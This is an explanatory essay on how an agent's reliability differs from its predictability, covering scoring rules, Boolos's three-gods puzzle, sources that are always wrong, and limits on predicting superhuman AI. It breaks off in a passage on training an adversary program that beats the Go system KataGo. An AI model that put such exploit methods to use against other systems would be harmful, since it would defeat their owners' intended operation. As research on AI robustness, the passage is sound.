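# Reliability and predictability: whether one can predict that an agent will be unreliable

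## What the two words mean and how they are related

An agent, which may be a person, a machine, a computer program or an institution, is reliable if it usually does what people rely on it to do. It is predictable if someone can tell beforehand what it will do or whether it will succeed. These are different qualities, although ordinary speech often treats the two words as near-synonyms, and some agents have both, such as a colleague who is at her desk at nine every morning. A bus that never runs on Sundays is unreliable for anyone who needs it then, but people who live on the route can predict that it won't come. A good comedian reliably gets laughs every night, with lines that the audience can't predict.

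Whether one can predict that an agent will be unreliable depends on who is predicting and on what they want to predict, which could be how often the agent will fail, whether it will fail this time, or what it will do when it fails. It also depends on the definition of "reliable", a word that engineers, psychologists, weather forecasters, philosophers and AI researchers do not all use in the same way.

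### Reliability

Reliability is the share of cases in a stated class in which an agent does what someone relies on it to do, judged by a stated standard. This share depends on both the class and the standard. The same train may arrive within fifteen minutes of its scheduled time on 98 days in 100, but within two minutes on only 60. If its late days are concentrated in January, both figures will be lower for that month.

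Engineers write these qualifiers into their definitions. The industrial standard IEC 61508-4, as reproduced in the chapter *Integrity*, defines safety integrity, a concept close to reliability, as the probability that a safety-related system satisfactorily performs specified functions under all the stated conditions and within a stated period. In machine learning, the class is a probability distribution. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that, in the classical theory, a program's accuracy is the probability that it correctly labels a case drawn at random from the distribution that supplied its training examples. Fresh draws from that distribution give an unbiased estimate of the accuracy, but this guarantee doesn't hold for cases from a different distribution.

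*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) defines reliability as a capacity that the system has demonstrated in previous performance of the same task. The study asked experts from engineering, medicine, aerospace and defence what stood in the way of trusting autonomous systems, then defined the terms that came up. Its definition describes the evidence for reliability more than reliability itself. Past performance is a good guide to the next case only as far as that case resembles the earlier ones.

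Psychologists who design tests use "reliability" differently, to mean consistency. A test is reliable if the same person gets about the same score on retaking it. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms heavy is perfectly reliable in this sense, though it never gives the right weight. Its error is systematic, meaning that it repeats in the same direction. A scale that reads two kilograms heavy one morning and two kilograms light the next has a random error, which varies from occasion to occasion.

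In weather forecasting, reliability means calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. A forecaster is reliable in this sense if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. She can achieve this without knowing anything about tomorrow if she forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day. Her forecasts would then lack discrimination, which is the ability to separate wet days from dry ones.

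The concept closest to the success rate comes from epistemology. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Grote and colleagues discuss a descendant of this view, computational reliabilism, on which (roughly) a user is justified in trusting a model that has a history of correct outputs. A process's truth-ratio, the share of the beliefs it produces that are true, is a success rate with truth as the standard, so reliabilists and engineers measure much the same thing, though for different purposes. On the classic view, my belief about what I see can be justified even if I have no idea how good my eyesight is, but someone deciding whether to use an agent needs some idea of how reliable it is.

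### Predictability

Predictability is how well a given predictor, with given information, can tell in advance whether an agent will succeed or how it will behave. It is always relative to the predictor and what they know. For example, a magician can predict which card will come up in a trick that is unpredictable to the audience.

The predictor may be a person, a separate model, or the agent itself if it can state its confidence. AI researchers use the word "assessor" for a person or separate model that predicts whether an agent will succeed on a given case. The predictor may see only a description of the case, or also the agent's answer. Seeing the answer makes the prediction easier, but an assessor who waits for it cannot warn anyone before the agent acts.

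Predictability depends on what is being predicted as much as on the predictor. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, point out that a passenger in a self-driving car doesn't need to foresee every action of the car, only whether it will arrive safely. An agent's output can also be easy to predict when its correctness is not. Anyone can predict the output of a program that sends every customer complaint to the same department, but predicting whether that output is right requires knowing where the complaint belongs, which is what the program was supposed to determine.

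Predictability is different from determinism. A pseudorandom number generator is fully deterministic, but someone who doesn't know its starting value can only guess the next digit. A casino can't predict a single spin of the wheel, yet it can forecast its yearly takings quite well. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction. It defines predictability by whether anyone can foresee, at the time of deployment, what an AI system will do, whether or not the outcome follows logically from the system's workings. This includes correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones. The two obstacles to prediction are usually called aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible randomness, and epistemic uncertainty, which more information or a better model could remove. Determinism rules out aleatoric uncertainty, but any amount of epistemic uncertainty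 may remain.

Several writers on military and safety-critical AI distinguish reliability from predictability. Doyle and colleagues say the two differ because failing could be predictable. Their entry on the subject cites Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross says that a system can carry out its function reliably while its effects in a particular circumstance remain unpredictable, and that a system can be predictable in its general functioning and still fail frequently.

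The ICRC's example is the anti-personnel landmine. A mine that goes off every time something above a certain weight presses on it is highly reliable, and it is predictable in the narrow sense that people know how it works. But it is highly unpredictable in the broad sense of knowing what will result from laying it, because nobody knows who will step on it or when. One could add that the mine is highly reliable only if the standard is detonation. If the standard is harming soldiers and nobody else, its reliability depends on who happens to step on it.

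### Rate, occasion and manner

Suppose a parcel service loses one parcel in fifty. A shop that has sent thousands of parcels knows this and keeps spare stock. It has predicted the *rate* of failure, how often the agent fails, but not the *occasion*, because it cannot say which customer's parcel will go missing. The *manner* of failure is whether the missing parcels vanish or turn up at the depot three weeks later. The shop needs to know this to decide whether to send a replacement or ask the customer to wait.

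One can know any of these without the others. Railway engineers design signals to show "stop" when they lose power. The engineers know in advance how the signals will fail in that case, but may have little idea when.

The rate is usually the easiest to learn, because a track record is enough if conditions hold steady. But failures often follow a pattern that the rate doesn't show. Software fails on the specific inputs that trigger a bug, and a second copy of the program will fail on the same inputs. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter on this problem, notes that a machine-learned model's mistakes may also correlate with particular features of the input in ways that are not obvious, or affect some subpopulations more than others. If three copies of a program each fail on 30% of cases, all three will fail together on only 2.7% of cases if their failures are independent, but on 30% if they fail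 on the same inputs. In the second case, the extra copies don't improve reliability.

### Reliability as a mean, predictability as a spread

Let *p* be the chance that an agent succeeds on a case, given everything the predictor knows about that case. The agent's reliability, *r*, is the mean of *p* over the whole class of cases. It is also the base rate, the overall share of successes, which a predictor can use without knowing anything about the particular case.

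The Brier score measures how good a set of forecasts is. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. A forecaster who states *q* when the true chance is *p* can expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The best she can do is to state *q* = *p*, which leaves p(1 − p). Averaging over all cases, and using the fact that the mean of *p*² is *r*² + Var(*p*), gives

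best Brier score = E[p(1 − p)] = r(1 − r) − Var(p)

A forecaster who states the base rate every time scores r(1 − r). Var(*p*), the variance of *p*, is how much she improves on that score by knowing something about the individual cases. Reliability is therefore the mean of *p*, and predictability beyond the base rate is its spread. Skill is Var(*p*) divided by r(1 − r). It is 0 for a forecaster who cannot improve on the base rate and 1 for one who is never wrong.

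Three hypothetical agents, Even, Sharp and Blurred, each process 70% of invoices correctly. Even has the same 70% chance of getting any invoice right. Sharp gets every typed invoice right and every handwritten one wrong, and 70% of invoices are typed. Blurred gets 90% of domestic invoices right and 50% of foreign ones, and half the invoices are foreign.

Suppose also that a correct result is worth 1, a mistake is worth −5, and handing the invoice to a person is worth 0. If an agent has chance *p* of handling an invoice correctly, using it on that invoice has an expected value of p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5, which is positive only if *p* is above five sixths.

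| Agent | Chance of success | Reliability | Best Brier score | Skill | Best value per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.7 on all | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharp | 1 on 70%, 0 on 30% | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Blurred | 0.9 on half, 0.5 on half | 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.2 |

An office that uses any of the three machines for every invoice loses 0.8 per invoice. With Even, the office can do no better than switch it off. With Sharp, it can give the machine only the typed invoices and earn 1 on each. With Blurred, it can give the machine only the domestic invoices and earn 0.4 on each, or 0.2 averaged over all invoices.

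Setting 6r − 5 equal to 0.7 gives *r* = 0.95. At these stakes, Even, whose failures nobody can foresee, would have to be right 95% of the time to be worth as much as Sharp, which is right 70% of the time and fails where everyone expects it to. If a mistake lost only 1, Even would need to be right 85% of the time. Blurred would then be worth no more than Even at 70%, since using the machine on a foreign invoice would, on average, neither gain nor lose anything. Spread in reliability adds value only when it changes the decision in some cases.

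Predictability depends on what the predictor knows. A clerk who must assign invoices in sealed envelopes cannot tell typed from handwritten, so for her Sharp has a 70% chance of success on every invoice, just like Even. When she opens the envelopes, the spread of *p* rises to its maximum and the mean stays the same. Two observers who agree about the class and the standard should therefore agree about an agent's reliability, but may rightly disagree about its predictability.

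Zhou and colleagues report figures for a real system with almost the same mean. GPT-3 Davinci, a language model from 2020, got 68.9% of a set of data-formatting tasks right, so always predicting the base rate would give a Brier score of about 0.21. A small assessor that received a description of the task, but not the model's answer, scored 0.125. The model's own confidence, which is available only after running it, scored 0.096. These scores correspond to a skill of roughly 0.42 for the assessor and 0.55 for the model's confidence.

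In a competition where AI agents had to complete navigation tasks in a simulated environment, forecasting the overall success rate every time gave a Brier score of 0.248. Forecasting each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and adding the features of the individual task lowered it to 0.148. Most of the improvement came from knowing the agent's rate rather than the details of the occasion (the task).

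### What the predictor can do with the information

A predictor can have the relevant information and be unable to use it. The formal definition that Zhou and colleagues propose takes account of this. They define the unpredictability Q of a situation as the smallest expected loss that any predictor in a given family can achieve:

Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ], with the minimum taken over all predictors p̂ in the family F

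Here *i* is the case, *s* the system and *u* the user. *V* is validity, the chosen measure of success or safety, and *v* is its actual value. *S* is a strictly proper scoring rule (such as the Brier score), a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probabilities. The family F contains the predictors that someone can train and test within a certain budget. If F contains every function of the information and *S* is the Brier score, then Q is E[p(1 − p)]. If F is smaller, Q may be higher.

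Their illustration uses six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, each with an expected validity of 62.5%. Predicting from the base rate alone would therefore give a Brier score of about 0.234 for each car. The cars differ in where they fail on a grid of road conditions, with windingness on one axis and fogginess on the other. A simple S-shaped curve relating success to windingness predicts well for car A, and the same kind of curve works for car B with fogginess. Cars C and D require both features. The failures of E and F follow patterns that no such simple function captures, if they follow any pattern at all. A driver who looks out of the window can judge when to use car A or B, but can hardly predict when E or F will fail.

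From this Zhou and colleagues conclude that, all else being equal, the more predictable system is preferable, which seems right. They also claim that predictability should take priority over performance. The six cars cannot support this stronger claim because they all perform equally well. In the invoice example, if Even were right 99% of the time, it would yield 0.94 per invoice, comfortably more than Sharp, even though Sharp has a perfect skill score.

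### The base-rate trap

Reliability and predictability are distinct but not independent. The spread of *p* can never exceed *r*(1 − *r*), which approaches 0 as *r* approaches 0 or 1. An agent that always succeeds or always fails is perfectly predictable to anyone who knows that it does. Skill is then undefined, because a forecaster cannot improve on that knowledge.

Raw accuracy can mislead when an agent's success rate is near either extreme. If an agent succeeds on 5% of cases, someone who forecasts failure every time is correct 95% of the time. Someone who always gives a 5% chance of success gets a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than the best possible score for Blurred. Yet neither forecaster can tell one case from another. Raw accuracy in forecasting a bad agent mostly measures how bad the agent is, which is the reason for using skill instead.

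Zhou and colleagues compare several programs that route complaints to one of five departments. They define predictability as the probability that the best available predictor correctly anticipates whether the program is right. They give a predictability of 0.20 for a program that picks a department at random and is right 20% of the time, and 0.70 for one that sends everything to a department where only 15% of complaints belong. Both numbers are too low under that definition, because a predictor who always expects a mistake will be correct 80% of the time about the random program and 85% of the time about the constant one.

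Their conclusion that randomness makes a program harder to predict still holds when one looks at skill. No fact about a complaint helps predict a random choice, so skill is zero. But someone who can recognise which complaints belong to the department the constant program always chooses knows exactly when that program will be right.

Calibration has the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues reproduce results for an assessor that predicts the success of fifteen language models from ratings of what each question demands. Its calibration error was smallest, at 0.004, for the weakest model, Babbage-002, which got 10.2% of the questions right. For GPT-4o, which got 71.3% right, the error was 0.014. But discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.786 for Babbage-002, near the bottom of the list, and 0.882 for GPT-4o,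 at the top. Guessing would score 0.5. The calibration error for Babbage-002 was probably so small because it is easy to be well calibrated about a model that nearly always fails.

### Is a predictable failure just reliability on a narrower class?

One might object that Sharp is a perfectly reliable agent for typed invoices, not an unreliable agent with predictable failures, and that someone has been giving it the wrong work. Reliability is always relative to a class of cases, so one can shrink the class until it contains no failures. The concept of predictability then seems to add nothing.

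Reliabilists face a version of this difficulty, known as the generality problem. When a man sees a cow at dusk, his belief can be described as formed by vision, by vision in poor light, or by vision in poor light of a large animal forty metres away. Each description picks out a type of process with its own truth-ratio, and reliabilists need a reason to choose one. If they can narrow the type without limit, they can reach one that covers only this belief. Its truth-ratio is 1 if the belief is true and 0 if it is false, so calling the process reliable would only mean that the belief is true.

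There is also a class of invoices on which Even never makes a mistake, namely the ones it got right, but nobody can pick them out until someone has checked the answers. If narrowing the class were enough, every agent that ever succeeds would count as perfectly reliable on something, and calling an agent "reliable" wouldn't help anyone decide whether to use it. The objection works only if someone can recognise the narrower class beforehand, which means predicting where the agent will succeed. It therefore still depends on Sharp's predictability, under another name.

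Grote and colleagues describe a proposal by Buijsman that limits the narrowing in another way. On this view, an output need only be reliable within a local range of circumstances. A measure of similarity fixes the range, which must be large enough that the connection between input and output is not accidental. This may well be enough for a theory of justified belief, since it stops the range from narrowing to a single case, but the user of an agent also needs to know whether her case falls within the range. Even if typed invoices form a neat range by any measure of similarity, the clerk with the sealed envelopes still cannot tell whether the invoice she is holding belongs to it.

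She needs something closer to what Zhou and colleagues call a validity envelope, the conditions under which someone can predict that operation will be valid. In practice, this can be as simple as using the system only if an assessor puts the chance of success above some threshold. In the data-formatting experiment, which covered four versions of GPT-3, the researchers rejected every task to which their assessor gave less than a 1% chance. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers, and the share of correct answers among the remaining tasks rose from 55.2% to 69.2%. A machine could therefore identify, before running the models, a narrower class of tasks on which they were more reliable, though they still failed on about 31% of those tasks.

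When the class is recognisable, the objector's description is harmless and often convenient. "Reliable in clear weather" is a reasonable description to put in the manual of a car that cannot cope with fog. But such a description helps only people who can decline the other cases. A commuter may be able to stay at home in fog, but an ambulance service on a mountain road has to answer every call, so the reliability that matters to it is the share of all calls on which the car gets through.

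## A source that is always wrong

An agent that never does what people rely on it to do has a reliability of 0, and anyone who knows this can predict every failure. The agent may still be useful. If a passenger always points down the wrong road at a fork, a driver who knows this can take the other road.

### Boolos's three gods

In 1996 the philosopher George Boolos published what he called the hardest logic puzzle ever. Three gods, A, B and C, are True, False and Random in some order. True always speaks truly, False always speaks falsely, and Random answers by chance. The solver must work out which god is which by asking three yes-no questions, each to a single god. The gods understand English but reply "da" or "ja", and the solver doesn't know which means yes.

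The solver can deal with both the liar and the language by replacing a question *q* with "If I asked you *q*, would you say 'ja'?" Suppose that "ja" means yes and that the right answer to *q* is yes. True would say "ja" to *q*, so he truthfully answers "ja". False would say "da" to *q*, so the honest reply to the longer question is no, but he lies about that too and says "ja", which cancels the first lie. If "ja" means no, both gods still say "ja". So "ja" from either god indicates that the answer to *q* is yes, and "da" indicates that it is no.

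The trick fails on a god who picks his word by tossing a coin, so the solver must first find a god who is not Random. The solution in *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever* (Rabern and Rabern, 2008) starts by asking B the nested version of "Is A Random?" If B is True or False, "ja" means that A is Random, so C is not, and "da" means that A is not. If B is Random, his answer is worthless, but neither A nor C is Random. The solver therefore goes to C after "ja" and to A after "da", and always reaches a god who is not Random. Asking that god the nested versions of "Are you True?" and "Is B Random?" then settles all three identities.

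The solver needs all three questions. The gods can stand in six orders, and the first answer leaves four of them possible. Two more yes-no answers can tell those four apart, but only if both answers carry information. When the solver asks the second question, she doesn't yet know whether she is talking to True or to False, but either god's answer would be equally informative.

Rabern and Rabern also noticed that Boolos's own wording makes Random less random than most commentators had assumed. In Boolos's rules, the coin in Random's head decides whether he speaks truly or falsely. He is therefore either a truth-teller or a liar for the moment, and a nested question about what he would say "in your current mental state" gets the right answer from him too, so the solver doesn't need to avoid him. If she asks him "Are you going to answer this question with a lie?", he must say no whichever way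 the coin falls. She can be certain of his answer without knowing whether it will be a lie. Random becomes useless to her only under Rabern and Rabern's modified rule, in which the coin picks the word he says.

Gabriel Uzquiano's still harder version lets Random stay silent too. Wheeler and Barahona, in *Why the hardest logic puzzle ever cannot be solved in less than three questions*, again use the first question to find a god who is not Random. They also consider Uzquiano's suggestion that True and False might foresee how Random's coin will land. The other gods could then predict Random's behavior entirely, but the solver still could not learn anything from his answers.

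The nested question works on False because he lies about everything, including what he would say. Most people who are wrong do not lie like this. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say yes if asked whether it is, and will truthfully say that she would say yes, so the nested question gets the same wrong answer as the direct one. To use a source that is mistaken rather than lying, one has to know that it is mistaken and reverse its answers oneself.

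### How much a yes or no is worth

Information theory puts a number on this. Suppose that a source answers yes-no questions and gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right. Engineers call this a binary symmetric channel. Ozgur (2024), in *Lecture 19*, a set of notes for a Stanford course, measures what the reply Y reveals about the true answer X by their mutual information:

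I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If yes and no are equally likely to be right, X and Y each have an entropy of 1. The pair has an entropy of 1 + H(*e*), where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Each reply therefore carries 1 − H(*e*) bits. This is 1 bit for a source that is always right (*e* = 0) or always wrong (*e* = 1), and 0 bits at *e* = 0.5, where the reply is unrelated to the truth. A source that is wrong 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits per reply, as much as one that is right 90% of the time, while one that is right 60% of the time carries only 0.03.

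The quantity 1 − H(*e*) is also the channel's capacity. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a sender who encodes a long message well can send it through a noisy channel at any rate below capacity, with as small a chance of error as she likes. Moitra (2022), in *Error Correction and Shannon's Noisy Coding Theorem*, states the formula only for *e* up to one half. This also covers higher error rates, because a receiver who reverses every answer turns a channel that errs 90% of the time into one that errs 10% of the time.

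The crudest code, which Moitra also describes, is repetition. Someone who asks a source that is wrong 90% of the time the same question five times, reverses each reply and goes with the majority will be wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. But this holds only if the source's errors are independent, and a person who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will make the same mistake all five times.

A high error rate does not by itself make a source informative. A fraud detector that flags every payment when only 5% are fraudulent is wrong 95% of the time, so reversing it gives the right answer 95% of the time. But the reversed detector labels every payment "not fraud", which its owner could do without it. The formula doesn't apply here because all the detector's errors are on honest payments. A source is worth reversing only if its answers vary with the truth.

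### More than two possible answers

Reversing an answer is easy when there is only one alternative. Suppose instead that a question has five possible answers, all equally likely to be right, and that a source always gives a wrong one, choosing each of the four wrong answers equally often. The true answer has an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and so does the reply. There are 20 equally likely pairs of a true answer and a wrong reply, so the pair has an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. The mutual information is

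2.32 + 2.32 − 4.32 = 0.32 bits

With five options, a truth-teller would supply all 2.32 bits. The source that is always wrong rules out only one option, which raises the listener's chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%. With *n* options, it supplies log₂(*n*/(*n* − 1)) bits, which is a full bit when *n* is 2 but only about 0.15 bits when *n* is 10.

The listener knows how often this source fails and when, because it fails every time, but she doesn't know which wrong option it will name. If she knew that it always named the option after the right one on a list, returning to the top after the last, she could step back by one and recover the full 2.32 bits. Similarly, anyone who knows that a clock is always exactly two hours behind can use it to work out the correct time.

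Sometimes the listener can get around the limit by changing the question. If the source is also wrong about yes-no questions, she can ask whether the answer is among the first two options, reverse the reply, and continue in the same way. She will find the answer in at most three questions. Repeating the original question is slower. If the source picks a wrong answer at random each time, she will need a little over eight replies on average to see all four wrong options. Neither method works with a source that answers each question once, in a fixed form, as most automatic classifiers do.

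### Four ways to route a complaint

Zhou and colleagues give an example of four programs that each route consumer complaints to one of five departments. The departments are the right destination for 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5% of complaints. One program always chooses the fourth department, one chooses at random, one (the "optimal") always chooses correctly, and one (the "pessimal") always chooses incorrectly. The published predictability figures for two of the programs are too low by the paper's own definition. The table lists the published figures alongside two others: how often a forecaster is right if she gives the same verdict, "right" or "wrong", about every complaint, and how many bits of information the program's choice gives about the correct department. The number of bits for the pessimal program assumes that it picks each wrong department equally often.

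| Program | Accuracy | Published predictability | Best fixed verdict is right | Bits about the correct department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 ("wrong") | 0 |
| Random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 ("wrong") | 0 |
| Optimal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 ("right") | 2.12 |
| Pessimal | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 ("wrong") | 0.31 |

The 0.20 for the random program is its accuracy, which is the score of a forecaster who always expects it to succeed. The 0.70 for the constant program comes from an assumption that 30% of the uncertainty in the task is irreducible, which Zhou and colleagues take to limit any predictor to 0.70. This may be the limit for naming the right department, but predicting whether the constant program is right is easier, since one only has to say whether the complaint belongs to the fourth department. The limit also conflicts with the optimal program's score of 1.00. If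 nobody could work out the right department for some complaints, no program given only the complaint could always choose it.

After the correction, the table still supports the main point Zhou and colleagues wanted to make with it, that accuracy and predictability are different. The optimal and pessimal programs have opposite accuracies, but both are perfectly predictable. The paper's claim that randomness pushes predictability far below the ceiling is true of skill but not as stated, since the random program's 0.80 is above 0.70.

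They also argue that a simple program is not necessarily easy to predict, because finding out where the constant program fails would mean learning the original classification problem. This is nearly right, but the forecaster would only need to learn a reduced version of the problem, separating the fourth department from the other four without telling those four apart.

Zhou and colleagues say that designers must balance predictability against performance, because a system that always fails is fully predictable. The last column of the table supports them. Without any program, a clerk who sends every complaint to the most common department is right 35% of the time. If she knows that the pessimal program is always wrong and rules out its choice, she is right about 41% of the time, so predicting the program's failures perfectly improves her accuracy by only about six percentage points.

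The paper applies the same idea to the competition in which AI agents carried out navigation tasks. An entrant called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable, and the paper suggests that a plot of accuracy against predictability could make Juohmaru preferable. Such a plot cannot settle which agent is preferable, since each is ahead on one axis. It also matters how much of Juohmaru's predictability comes merely from failing often.

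### Telling a reversed source from a random one

In Boolos's puzzle, the solver knows from the rules that one god always lies. Outside puzzles, someone whose source has just been wrong several times has to work out whether the source is always wrong, random or just unlucky.

Philosophers have built Bayesian models of this kind of learning, in which a listener revises her opinion of a source along with her opinion of what it says. In the best-known model, from Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random. A listener who catches the source in an error can therefore only conclude that it is random and ignore it. Christoph Merdes, Momme von Sydow and Ulrike Hahn, in *Formal Models of Source Reliability* (2021), compare this model with one by Erik Olsson, in which a source's chance of being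 right can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. A listener who uses Olsson's model can come to treat a report as evidence for its opposite.

For example, suppose a source is straight (right 90% of the time), random (right 50% of the time) or reversed (right 10% of the time), and the listener initially assigns probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% to these possibilities. She tests the source on yes-no questions whose answers she knows, and it gets every one wrong. After each wrong answer, she multiplies the three probabilities by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, then rescales them to add up to 1.

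| Wrong answers in a row | Straight | Random | Reversed | Chance that the next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 24% |
| 1 | 29% | 52% | 19% | 46% |
| 3 | 1% | 46% | 53% | 71% |
| 5 | under 1% | 21% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 | under 1% | 1% | 99% | 89% |

After one wrong answer, the odds still slightly favour going along with the source, but after three she should bet against it. If she had given the reversed case no probability at the start, the last column would have risen towards 50% without passing it, so she would never have had a reason to bet against the source, however many wrong answers it gave in a row.

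It takes longer to tell a reversed source from a random one than to rule out a straight one. Each wrong answer makes the reversed case only 1.8 times as likely relative to the random one, while a right answer makes it one-fifth as likely, so one right answer offsets the evidence from nearly three wrong ones.

The starting probabilities matter a good deal if the listener picked the source because of its bad record. Among 1,000 people who answer by tossing a coin, about one will get ten questions in a row wrong. If the listener thinks only one source in 1,000 is reversed and the rest are random, ten straight errors raise the probability that this source is reversed to only about 26%. She would need to test the source on new questions before betting against it.

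She also needs questions whose answers she can check. A truthful source in one possible world and a reversed source in the opposite world would say the same things, so she cannot tell them apart by their statements alone. If she judges a source by her own opinions, she may mistake disagreement for reversal. Two people who disagree about nearly everything could each conclude that the other is a reversed source, and at most one would be right.

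### How common are reversed sources?

Sources that are wrong much more than half the time on evenly balanced yes-no questions are probably rare. A source with no information about the answers would be right about half the time. To do much worse, a source has to respond to the truth but give the opposite answer, and this usually has a particular cause, such as crossed wires or a misplaced minus sign. Reversed sources of this kind are the most useful, because the fault stays the same and anyone who finds it can correct for it.

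People can also be consistently wrong about a narrow class of questions. Reno, Nevada, is west of Los Angeles, but many Americans will say it is east because Nevada is east of California. On a quiz of only such questions, a well-informed person would look like False. The same person would do well on randomly chosen geography questions, and anyone who reversed her answers to those would get most of them wrong.

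A deliberate liar is less dependably wrong than a device with faulty wiring. He wants his listener to believe something false, so once he realises that she is reversing his answers, he can mislead her by telling the truth. He is as useful to her as a truth-teller only while he doesn't know that she has found him out.

In March 2023, the investment firm Tuttle Capital Management opened a fund that bet against the stock picks of Jim Cramer, an American television host whom many viewers joked about as a reliably bad guide. The fund lost money and closed early the next year. The loss is weak evidence about Cramer, since share prices were rising and most bets against shares would have lost money over that period, but it does not support the idea that his picks were reliably wrong. If they were no better or worse than chance, the fund's investors would have gained nothing by betting against them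 and would still have paid trading costs.

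## Go programs that win by unforeseen moves and lose to a known trick

A weak chess player facing a world champion can't predict the champion's next move, but she can be nearly certain that she will lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, discusses a similar case in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart, so he would guess the same move for both in any position. But his belief that Kasparov is the better player is still testable, because it leads him to expect Kasparov to win.

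In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. His confidence depends on the friend wanting him to catch the flight, planning competently and knowing the city. If he is wrong about any of these, he may well find out late, because he can't tell a short cut from a wrong turn.

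In another post from 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky adds that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the surer he becomes of losing. A reader replied that an opponent who moves at random is just as hard to predict, but each surprise then makes one surer of winning. Both are right, because a surprising move may be brilliant or terrible, and an onlooker who can't judge the move must rely on what she already knows of the player's strength.

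### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where hardly any professional would have played at that stage. Some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play put the probability of a person choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and won the match four games to one.

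The result had surprised people too. Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1 after studying games AlphaGo had played five months earlier, but the program had improved since. To predict the winner, one needed good evidence of how strong AlphaGo had become, but didn't need to foresee move 37.

### Can anyone predict a smarter agent?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence*, offers a proof that nobody can consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its goals. It runs as follows:

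1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person.
2. She can then make the same decisions herself.
3. That makes her as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition, so no person can predict those decisions.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves.

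The argument assumes that the predictor has no help from the machine. Someone with a second copy of a deterministic chess program can run it to find the next move without understanding chess. Arbital's version includes this condition, but Yampolskiy's proof does not.

The conclusion is also compatible with predicting most decisions, since it only rules out predicting all of them. When a strong player has just lost a queen and can take one back, a beginner can often guess the next move. But she can't consistently foresee the moves that make the strong player better than she is, because if she could, she would play them herself.

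The argument also doesn't apply to outcomes. Someone can know that Kasparov will win without being able to play like him, so predicting the outcome involves no contradiction. Yampolskiy accepts this, and acknowledges that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

Limits can also be predictable. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Some limits hold for any intelligence. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown more than 200 million times, so an error that began the size of an atom is as large as the disks that the ball bounces off. We can therefore predict that even a superintelligence would fail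 to say where the ball will be by then.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes 100% safe AI impossible. This follows only if safety depends on foreseeing each action, and the example of the passenger on the way to the airport shows that it doesn't always. The conclusion is more plausible where nobody knows all the rules. A program that talks to people may influence them in ways nobody has thought of, whereas the possible effects of a chess program are easy to list because it can only name a move.

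The proof also doesn't cover mistakes. Copying a strong player's blunders wouldn't make anyone a strong player, so a much weaker player could know exactly where the stronger one will go wrong. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls an agent "efficient" if it never makes a mistake that people can predict. A program can be far better than any human in ordinary play and still not be efficient in this sense.

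### How to beat KataGo

KataGo, released in 2019, is a freely available Go program that learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches ahead from the current position. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started from random play and faced fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming an opponent like itself.

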